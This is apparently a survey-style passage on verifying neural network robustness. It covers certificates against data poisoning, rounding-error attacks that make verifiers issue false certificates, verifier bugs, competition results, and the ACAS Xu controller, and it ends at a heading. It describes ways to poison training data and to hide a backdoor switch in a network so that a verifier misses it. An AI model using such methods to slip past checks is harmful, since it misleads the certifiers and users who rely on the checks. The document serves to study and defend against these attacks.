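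For one MNIST network and a per-pixel limit of 0.03, the verifier found 695 counterexamples, and the panel accepted the new label in 48 of them (6.9%). The researchers then checked by hand, rejecting 13 of the 48 and adding 44 that the panel had missed, for a total of 79 (11.4%). The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts. For one CIFAR-10 network, the panel accepted 12 of 615 (1.95%), and the manual check raised this to 35 (5.7%).

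Afzal and colleagues then changed the specification to allow any label that was reasonable for the original picture according to the panel, rather than requiring one label throughout the neighbourhood. On the MNIST network, the share of counterexamples that were not real errors fell to 3.2%, but the number of pictures that the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307, out of about 1,000. So the usual specification was somewhat too strict for this network, but most of the reported failures were real. The new guarantee also depends on the outputs of nine other networks, which may share the same mistakes.

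### Certificates against poisoned training data

All the certificates discussed so far apply to a network that is already trained. An attacker can also interfere earlier by adding false examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. If a spam filter learns from users' reports, an attacker may only need to open an account to do this.

A common defence removes unusual examples before training. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived a limit on the damage any attacker could do to such a defence. They studied two filters. One removes examples that lie too far from the average of their class. The other measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

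Their argument uses the loss, a number that measures how badly a model fits an example. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so that total cannot be higher than the total for any other model one cares to name. Suppose the attacker adds a share ε of poisoned examples. For the named model, they add at most ε times its loss on the worst example that gets through the filter. Loss is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone is no higher than its total. Therefore

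> clean loss of the trained model ≤ average clean loss of the named model + ε × its worst loss on an allowed example

If the named model has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a worst allowed loss of 0.2, then with 30% poison the limit on the loss is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. For the classifiers used, each mistake has a loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most 8%, however the attacker arranges the poison. An algorithm searches for the named model that gives the lowest limit, and also produces a candidate attack.

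Steinhardt and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound and state two assumptions in their abstract. The clean training set must be large enough for its error to be close to the error on new data, and the filter must not remove clean examples that matter. They write that the bounds are for assessing a defence at the design stage, because computing them requires the clean data, which the user of a poisoned dataset doesn't have.

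"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" certified that, with 30% poisoned data, the error would be at most 7% for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, and at most 10% for distinguishing photographs of dogs and fish. No attack tested in the paper raised the error above 4%. But these figures assume an ideal filter that knows the true class averages, while a real filter has to compute them from the poisoned data. Against a real filter, the paper's attack shifted the averages enough to let worse examples through, and raised the error on the digits to 40%.

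Steinhardt and colleagues still reported a certificate for both image datasets with real filters and at most 5% poison. They searched for the worst attack by trying random ways of dividing the poison among a few points and keeping the most damaging one. Like CLEVER, this method estimates a maximum by sampling, so the reported limit could be too low.

A year later, the same three researchers attacked this family of defences in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They tested five filters, including versions of the two from 2017. Some filters flag examples with no close neighbours, so the researchers put many poisoned examples in nearly the same place. They proved that, for the simple classifiers they studied and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct poisoned points can achieve anything a more varied set could. To get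 past filters based on class averages, they searched for the most harmful points those filters would allow.

With 3% poisoned data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. These increases held whichever of the five filters the defender used. The attack had no appreciable effect on the digits 1 and 7. On dogs and fish, the error rose from 1% to 8%.

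The 2018 attacks did not refute the 2017 certificates or show that either assumption was false. Koh and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the certificates, which cover the digits fully and the dogs and fish "to a lesser extent". They ran their 2018 attacks on Enron and IMDB because those datasets had looked more vulnerable. The 2017 attacks had already raised the error on IMDB to 23% with 3% poison, even against the ideal filter. The 2017 upper limits for both text datasets were also far above the damage those attacks achieved, so the paper had not certified low error on either dataset.

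One of the 2018 tests gives some indirect support to the first assumption. If the attacks had worked by making the model fit its training data well but new data badly, a stronger penalty on large weights should have weakened them. Instead, for attacks against the filter based on distance from the class average, a stronger penalty generally increased the error.

The 2018 attacks did defeat the general idea that removing unusual examples is a safe defence. Later accounts don't always distinguish that idea from the 2017 paper's certified guarantee. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) cites the 2017 paper for a commonly used type of filter and writes that such defences "can be easily broken", citing the 2018 attacks.

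Researchers have since moved to certificates that do not rely on spotting unusual examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) covers an attacker who can insert or remove a limited number of training examples. The method splits the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote. One inserted example can change only one vote, so if a label wins by 60 votes to 40, nine insertions cannot change the result. The guarantee needs no assumption about what the poisoned examples look like, but the user has to replace one model with many.

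*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) instead certifies the training process. Its method can also handle backdoors, in which poisoned data teaches the model to give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears. The paper says methods that split the data cannot do this. It also says guarantees against poisoning have received less attention than guarantees about altered inputs. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) says its framework is the first general one that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training under a broad class of poisoning attacks.

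Poisoning also matters for certificates on altered inputs. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes an attack that slightly alters training images, without changing their labels, to shrink the certified radii of the model trained on them. Each certificate for such a model can still be valid, because the smoothing theorem does not depend on how the model was trained.

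## Does a proof about exact numbers hold on a real computer?

The proofs in the last two sections assume exact arithmetic, while computers round after almost every step. The rounding errors are usually far too small to change a label, but they could change it where two labels almost tie, and a guarantee covers every input in its range, including any like that.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

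Many networks run in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only every second one just after that. Computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision therefore gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 2^24. In double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, the answer is 1. The order also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

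A neuron may add hundreds of products, and rounding can make the sum depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the computer handles at once, and it can vary between runs. So a proof about exact numbers describes one function, while the actual program may compute any of several slightly different ones.

Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. Rounding errors in the verifier's calculations can make the certificate wrong even about the network in exact arithmetic. If the certificate is right about that network, rounding errors when the network runs can still change the label when the top two scores are nearly tied.

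### Darkened pictures against a complete verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a question about a network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver, which works in double precision. The attacker could submit any picture but could not change the network.

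The networks had adversarial training. MIPVerify proved them robust on 94.63% of MNIST test pictures for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and on 44.73% of CIFAR-10 pictures for changes of up to 2/255. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken a certified test picture until it only just passes verification.
2. Use the verifier to find the altered version, within the allowed range, where the original label's lead is smallest.
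3. Make random changes of up to two ten-millionths to that version until the running network gives it a different label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset, with five ways of computing the same network layers, and refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The number of refutations depended heavily on the software. On CIFAR-10, they refuted 25 of 32 certificates with Winograd convolution, a fast GPU algorithm, but only 7 with plain matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

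This attack failed against CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify a near-tie. To break its guarantee, Jia and Rinard had to let the attacker design the network. They built one with a neuron that stays at zero throughout the allowed range in exact arithmetic but that rounding can make nonzero. The rival score was only 10⁻⁷, so a tiny error was enough to change the label.

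They also warn against verifying at 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because the error depends on the network and may exceed this margin.

### A network built to mislead the verifier

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) also describes an attack on MIPVerify, but here the attacker supplies the network. The network has a neuron that computes W × b − W + 1, where W is a huge weight, such as 10^17, and b is 1 for some inputs and 0 for others. When b is 1, the exact answer is 1. The network gets this answer when it runs because it adds the 1 last. The solver computes the sum differently, loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0.

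The neuron can therefore work as a switch that the verifier wrongly treats as always off. Zombori and colleagues added it to an MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter's method. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch moves the label up by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST picture, so ordinary tests don't reveal the switch. But an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.1 can always turn it on, so the true error under attack is 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the switch.

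This guarantee was broken, not just narrowed, because the certificates were false even for the exact network.

Because a weight of 10^17 is easy to spot, Zombori and colleagues tested a disguised version of the basic switch. They used a weight of 2^54 and replaced it with smaller weights across 20 or 50 layers that multiply to the same value, so a typical weight was only about 6.5 or 2, respectively. At least 92% of these disguised networks misled MIPVerify with all three solvers tried.

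They also found a simple defence: changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge weights then no longer cancel. About half the time this disables the switch for good, and otherwise it makes the switch's signal too large for rounding to hide. When the second case was tested, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3% of test pictures. Changes this small did not affect the network's accuracy. Zombori and colleagues expect other numerical attacks to get past this defence.

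In brief tests, three other verifiers (Neurify, nnenum and RefinePoly) also issued false certificates for the altered MNIST network, though a programming error may explain Neurify's false certificates.

### Ordinary pictures at the edge of the radius

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein looked for false certificates on unaltered test pictures. Their attack moves a picture towards the nearest boundary between labels by exactly the certified radius, then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

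The paper uses two threat models. The weaker one counts a change as inside the radius if ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives a distance no larger than the radius. The stronger one requires the true distance to be inside the radius.

For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, so no attack within that distance should work. Jin and colleagues trained 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of MNIST digits. Under the weaker threat model, the highest success rate for attacks within that distance was 23.24%, for 1 against 5. Under the stronger one, no pair exceeded 0.16%. Many of the successes under the weaker threat model may come from rounding in the measurement of the attack rather than in the certificate.

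They tested neural networks only in the weaker model. They first found a successful attack, then ran a verifier to see whether it would certify a radius equal to the attack's distance. On a normally trained network with 100 hidden neurons, a solver-based verifier wrongly certified that radius for 1,531 of 9,671 pictures (15.83%).

These rates show how often a false certificate can be found when the radius sits almost exactly on the boundary, not how much protection a user loses. In one example, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attack's distance was 333.6087764918924. An attacker who can make a change that large can probably make a slightly larger one, which the certificate never covered.

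Jin and colleagues also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing with 100 noisy copies per picture. With 10,000 copies, the rate at the same noise level fell to 4.79%. More copies reduce sampling error but not rounding error, so most of the successes with 100 copies probably came from sampling error in the votes.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network might produce, whatever precision and order of addition its computer uses.

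Interval methods round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the interval contains the result that exact arithmetic would give. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval also contains the result the network computes on a real machine if the network adds in the same order and with the same precision as the verifier. They also prove that an interval can miss a possible result if the computer may add in any order.

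A verifier's interval can miss a computer's actual result if the two add the same numbers in different orders. Suppose the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2^24 in single precision. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 16,777,218. A computer that adds them as (2^24 + 1) + 1 rounds down twice and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

More refined verifiers have the same problem. For a sum of constants, CROWN and the similar DeepPoly reduce to the same interval calculation. DeepZ adds a safety margin, but the margin fails for a longer sum. A verifier could in principle use the order of addition that gives the lowest result, but sorting the numbers by size does not always find that order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard in general, which would mean that an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

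They then built networks whose behaviour depends on the computer. Each has a neuron that computes a sum much like 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, using fixed numbers that don't depend on the input picture. The network uses the result to detect the computer's precision or order of addition. If it detects the targeted environment, it changes its labels, and its accuracy on MNIST falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. When PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, ran the first order-detecting network on a GPU, accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one picture at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

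The researchers tested eight verifiers on 100 pictures, and tried the order-detecting networks in eight combinations of library, processor and number of pictures:

| | Precision | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |
| Environments that set it off | 1 of 2 precisions | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

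Every verifier missed the precision network and Order 3. Szász and colleagues attribute the successes on Order 2 to luck because none of the methods guarantees them.

The failures on Order 2 matter more than those on Order 3, because one ordinary setup triggered Order 2 and none of the tested environments triggered Order 3. Order 3's neuron adds 512 ones, a very large number and the negative of that number, and it changes the labels only if the computer adds the large number near the start. Even in the setup that triggered Order 2, the exact network behaves normally, so a certificate for the exact network can be true. The guarantee was narrowed because it did not cover all the computers on which people might run the network.

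### Can a cautious certifier absorb the rounding?

A certifier that underestimates robustness has some slack, which might be enough to cover rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that he and two colleagues had published the year before. The certifier uses the margin-over-slope argument with one limit on the slope for all inputs. It is formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so any rounding error must come from the network.

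Murray tested three normally trained single-precision networks, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). His first search allowed any single-precision input and any radius, and he stopped it after finding 30 false certificates for each network, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Slack alone therefore does not make the certifier sound.

The second search used ordinary test pictures and the standard Euclidean radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. It found no false certificates.

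Murray then assumed an attacker could change the weights. In the MNIST network, he added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, and the slope limit stays the same. But near a million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding the million rounds each neuron's value to that spacing. The subtraction removes the million but leaves the rounding errors, which are about a million times larger than before.

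The alteration lowered the network's accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 0.3, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates (0.25%). With similar changes to the other two networks, he refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9%) on CIFAR-10. The search can miss cases, so the true numbers may be higher.

### Allowing for rounding, and what it costs

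A larger slope limit would not fix this, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's repair keeps the exact network's slope limit L and accounts for rounding separately. Let E₀ be the most that rounding can change the margin at the original picture, and E₁ the most it can change the margin anywhere within distance r. The repaired certifier approves the picture only if

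> computed margin − L × r − E₀ − E₁ > 0

E₀ bounds the difference between the computed and exact margins at the original picture, and E₁ bounds that difference at the altered picture. L × r bounds how much the exact margin can change between the two pictures. With a computed margin of 2, L = 4 and r = 0.3, the old test subtracts only L × r and passes with 0.8 to spare. If E₀ is 0.1 and E₁ is 0.2, subtracting them as well leaves 0.5, so the picture still passes. If both are 0.5, the result is −0.2 and the picture fails.

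The program calculates these limits layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by a limited factor, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of its numbers. For a sum of n products in single precision, the new error is at most about n/2^24 times the sum of the products' absolute values, whatever the order of addition. In the three-number example above, that allows an error of about 3, more than the difference of 2 between the two answers. Murray therefore does not have to find the worst order. He relies on standard error analysis for this, because his machine-checked proof covers only one order.

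The repaired certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It certified nothing at the standard radii on the networks with manipulated weights, because their huge numbers make E₀ and E₁ huge too.

On normally trained networks it certifies somewhat fewer inputs. If users can also run the network in double precision before deployment, they can measure some of the rounding error and recover part of the loss. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified, including results for handwritten characters (EMNIST) and particle physics data (HIGGS):

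| Network | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because each picture contains many numbers, which increases the rounding error, and the certified radius r is small, which keeps the allowance L × r small. The EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. The repair causes no loss on any of these networks in double precision, but it cannot certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

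Certifying one input takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, an implementation of DeepPoly that can also allow for rounding. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly kept only 7.3% of its correct certificates when it allowed for single-precision rounding, even though the comparison undercounted its rounding errors. Murray's method kept 76.6%.

Other repairs also have limits. Jin and colleagues recalculated the radius with intervals that round outwards, which reduced their attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero, but they left neural networks for later work. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to a coarse grid so that every computer gets the same answer, but there is much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. Program verifiers that model each floating-point operation work only on small networks.

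Murray's certifier covers only fully connected networks of a standard type, and nobody has proved its Python code correct. Its main theorem also assumes standard rounding, but the TensorFlow library replaces very small single-precision numbers with zero. Murray extends the theory to this case, but the machine-checked proof does not cover it.

### When nobody hostile supplies the weights

These results are mostly reassuring for someone who trains a network and runs it in single precision. Murray found no false certificate for an ordinary picture at a standard radius. The attacks on fixed networks by Jia and Rinard and by Jin and colleagues needed pictures or radii chosen to lie almost exactly on a boundary.

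The evidence is limited because Murray tested three fairly small networks with a search that can miss cases. When he ran the same networks in 16-bit arithmetic, his first search found false certificates at radii of up to 9 × 10⁻³, thousands of times larger than in single precision. Unusual weights can also arise without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite a case in which MIPVerify returned undefined values for networks whose developers had removed some connections to make them smaller.

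The risk is much greater when the person supplying the weights has a reason to cheat. Zombori and colleagues imagine a developer who submits a network to a certification authority and wants it to pass. A certificate that ignores rounding offers little protection here, because the developer can hide almost any behaviour behind a rounding error. The authority would need either a method that covers rounding, or a certificate that specifies the precision and order of addition and a way to ensure that the deployed network uses them.

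## Can the programs that issue the certificates be trusted?

Verifiers can have ordinary programming bugs as well as rounding errors. Bugs can do more damage because they can produce false certificates even when two labels are not nearly tied.

### A slope limit that was too low

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had published in 2021. It uses the margin-over-slope argument, with a separate slope limit (a Lipschitz bound) for each pair of labels:

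1. For each layer except the last, find the operator norm, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch the distance between two inputs.
2. Multiply these norms together. Replacing negative sums with zero never increases a distance, so the product limits the stretching of all these layers combined.
3. For labels A and B, take the difference between their weights in the last layer and multiply its length by that product. The result, L, is the most that A's lead over B can change per unit of distance.
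4. Certify label A at radius r if its lead over every other label is greater than r × L for that pair.

The check is sound only if no norm in step 1 is too low. The certifier estimated the norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the layer's weight matrix and that matrix's transpose. This turns the vector towards the direction that the layer stretches most. The estimate is how much the layer stretches the final vector. The layer stretches no vector by more than its true norm, so the estimate approaches that norm from below.

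A layer that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone has a norm of 2. Starting from (1, 1), the power method estimates the norm as 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. If a program stopped at 1.58 and the rest of the network added no stretching, it would certify a lead of 1.8 at radius 1, although the lead could change by 2 within that radius. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 however many steps the program ran.

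With enough steps the shortfall is usually tiny, but a bug made it large. The program rescaled the vector to length 1 after each step, and added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights are small, the vector can be much shorter than 10⁻⁹ before rescaling. The division then leaves it far too short, and the error builds up with each step. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the program's estimate was about 6% too low.

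An attacker can make weights small without changing what the network does by halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next. Tobler and colleagues did this repeatedly to an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test pictures were correctly labelled and robust at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified pictures, compared with the 24 certificates that Murray refuted through rounding.

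Another bug was in how the program handled ties. To compare the top-scoring label with the others, the program removed the top score from the list, but it also removed every score equal to it. If all the scores were equal, none were left to compare, and the program certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies on a boundary between labels, so its true radius is zero. A gradient search for inputs that make every score zero found examples for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

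These certificates were broken, although the slope theorem behind them is correct. The bugs seem to matter much less when nobody has tampered with the weights or the input. Tobler and colleagues ran both this program and their own formally verified certifier (the one Murray later tested for rounding errors) on robustly trained networks. The older program certified more test pictures, by 0.02 percentage points on MNIST, 0.05 on Fashion MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR-10. These differences suggest at most about 30 false certificates per 10,000 pictures. They consider the older program good enough for training networks, but not for certifying them in safety-critical use.

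### Planted counterexamples

When a verifier reports that a property is false, it can supply a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network, but when it reports that a property holds, there is usually nothing to check. Researchers therefore compare verifiers with one another, which can show that one has wrongly reported that a property holds only if another finds a counterexample.

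In 2023 this check failed at VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. One set of properties concerned vision transformers, image classifiers with a more complicated design than the networks described so far. No entrant found a counterexample to any of the properties, and a verifier called Marabou reported that all of them held, scoring 100%. Its results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

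Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, describe this case and offer a remedy: test questions whose answer is known to be "false". They trained 26 small networks on random points with random labels. For ten points per network, they chose an altered version within the allowed range and planted it as a counterexample:

1. They changed every input number by at least 98% of the allowed amount, which put the planted point near a corner of the range.
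2. They trained the network to mislabel that point, but stopped pushing once the wrong label led by 0.01, because a larger lead would make the point easier to find.
3. At the same time, they used adversarial training to make the network label the rest of the range correctly. Training against new attacks tended to undo earlier progress, so they kept reusing the attacks from the last 300 rounds.
4. They attacked the finished networks with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted point that an attack exposed.

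This left 206 of the 260 counterexamples. The counterexamples are hard to find because the mislabelled regions are tiny. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, changing each input number of a planted point by less than 0.001 was enough, on average, to restore the correct label. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary questions, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

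Three of the four verifiers tested "proved" some of the false properties. Marabou's 2023 version gave 29 false proofs across the two vision transformers and one network with a less common type of neuron. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave ten each. With a different search method, α,β-CROWN gave seven and NeuralSAT gave four. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version gave no false proofs, but neither could handle the transformers.

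The ten false proofs all involved average pooling, an operation that shrinks a picture by replacing each small window of pixels with its average. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate bounds with a software library called auto_LiRPA, which treated average pooling as if each window started where the previous one ended. When the windows were spaced differently, the library gave wrong bounds without a warning, a bug its developers have since fixed. Comparing the two verifiers would not have revealed the bug, because they shared it. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

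No verifier gave a false proof for any of the 137 counterexamples in fully connected and convolutional networks of the most common type. This is only mildly reassuring, because verifiers often reached the 100-second limit without an answer and so had fewer chances to give a wrong one. On the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only 25% of the ordinary properties.

### What the competition's results show

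VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one and gives nothing for "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers raised the penalty after 2022. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the same scoring in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and note that the organisers dropped an earlier speed bonus.

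The penalty is weaker than it looks, because the organisers scale the scores on each set of questions so that the best tool gets 100, and no tool scores below zero. In 2026, one error among the 1,080 questions about a sentence classifier lowered a tool's score by about 1.4 points out of 100. On a set of 12 questions, a single error reduced the verifier nnenum's score to zero despite three correct answers.

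The rules for counterexamples also matter because a counterexample is the main way to expose a false proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside those limits, and both answers could count as correct.

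Since 2026, an input that a tool submits as a counterexample must satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output themselves with fixed software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that gave the opposite answer. They acknowledge that rounding can still decide the closest cases.

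The table shows the 2026 results on the main set of 3,373 questions:

| Verifier | Incorrect | Correct | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 661 on the sentence classifier |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 | 86 on the sentence classifier, 8 on planted counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 | 54 on the sentence classifier |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 | Logic puzzles with known answers |
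| ACT | 10 | 1,558 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 | Logic puzzles with known answers |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | Planted counterexamples |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 0 | 1,677 to 3,108 | |

These "incorrect" counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate was an early prototype by one developer, who blames its poor result partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The 661 errors on the sentence classifier fit this explanation, since 662 of those properties were false. Agate had probably recognised most of them as false but submitted unusable counterexamples. The published totals don't show how many of the errors by NeuralSAT and nnenum were missing or invalid counterexamples.

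The table can also miss false proofs. SobolBox searches for violations and answers "holds" if its search suggests there are none, a method its developer describes as unsound. It earned full points for 204 such answers. On the image generators, nine of its "holds" answers were scored as correct, while no other verifier had more than eight.

The vision transformer questions from 2023 were still in use in 2026. ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved only 123. The people who set the questions had removed most pictures with known adversarial examples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may be better at these questions, but its score is no stronger evidence than Marabou's was.

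The same caution applies to tools with no recorded errors. Vibecheck came second overall with none, although its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it over two months. That is a good result for 3,108 answers, but for most of the properties it reported as true, it shows only that no other entrant produced a valid counterexample.

The 2026 table does not show whether verifiers have become more reliable since 2023, because the questions and counterexample rules had changed and thirteen tools took part, compared with seven in the final results for 2025. The organisers did remove some sources of error. Earlier tools each had their own program for reading specifications, and these programs differed slightly in what they accepted. The 2026 competition introduced a specification language with a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

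### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier supplies evidence when it reports that a property holds, so users can check the answer without trusting the verifier. The two-neuron network from the discussion of bound propagation shows how this can work. To prove that the margin stays positive, assume that it is zero or less, and write down what follows from that assumption and the allowed range:

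- x₁ + x₂ − 2h₂ − 0.2 ≤ 0 (the assumption)
- h₂ − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 ≤ 0 (the line above the second neuron)
- x₁ − 0.6 ≤ 0
- 0.3 − x₂ ≤ 0

Multiplying these by 1, 2, 0.5 and 2.5 respectively and adding them up cancels all the variables and leaves 0.1 ≤ 0, which is impossible. The proof is the list of four multipliers. Finding them for a large network may take hours and complicated software, but a short program can check the sum with exact fractions. If the verifier has to split the problem into cases, the proof needs a list for each case, and the checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

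The checker still needs inequalities that correctly describe the network. If it took them from a library that handled average pooling incorrectly, it would confirm a calculation that was correct but described a different network. It therefore has to derive them from the network itself, and users have to trust that derivation, the checker's code and the specification. Zhou and colleagues add that each proof-producing system works with one particular verifier, so it cannot be used to test most other verifiers.

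As a less demanding safeguard, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values fall within the bounds it has calculated. This can expose bugs but cannot rule them out, and ACT still had ten incorrect results in 2026.

Tobler and colleagues instead proved their certifier's code correct by writing it in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a written specification. They replaced the power method with Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes further roots to undo the repeated multiplication. For the layer with norm 2 in the earlier example, it gives 2.24, then 2.03, then 2.001. Stopping early leaves the estimate too high, so the certifier is too cautious but still sound.

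Users still have to trust Dafny and its compiler. IronFleet, whose build tool could report success after a crash, was also written in Dafny. The proof assumes several standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its model of a network leaves out biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum, and rounding, which Murray later addressed.

The certifier is practical for small networks. Calculating the slope limits took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 one, but this is done only once per network, and each input then takes about 8 milliseconds. Its main limitation is that it handles only simple fully connected networks. On CIFAR-10, it certified the correct label for 35.95% of test pictures at a distance of 0.141, compared with 78.1% for the best advanced networks, whose certifiers have no machine-checked proof.

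Checkable proofs are not yet standard. The 2026 competition did not require them for properties reported as true, and its organisers describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

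## Were controllers with verified neural networks safe in operation?

An open-loop property describes a controller's single output, while a closed-loop property describes how the controller and the machine behave together over time. Most verifiers prove open-loop properties, but people who fly or drive the machine want closed-loop ones, such as never hitting anything. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu is the best-known case in which open-loop properties held but closed-loop safety did not.

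### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers first computed the best advice for a grid of 120 million situations. For each one, a table holds a score for five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or right (3 degrees per second). Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the first tables took hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping entries where the values hardly varied cut this to about 2 gigabytes, which may still be too much for the certified computers on unmanned aircraft.

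The designers then trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the intruder, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine chosen values for the time and five possible previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 neurons in six layers. Together the networks contain about 600,000 weights, compared with 600 million numbers in the table.

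A network also gives an answer for every point between the grid points, and nobody can test all of those. Earlier tests had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that such tests could not rule out faulty answers, and built a verifier to rule them out.

### What Reluplex proved

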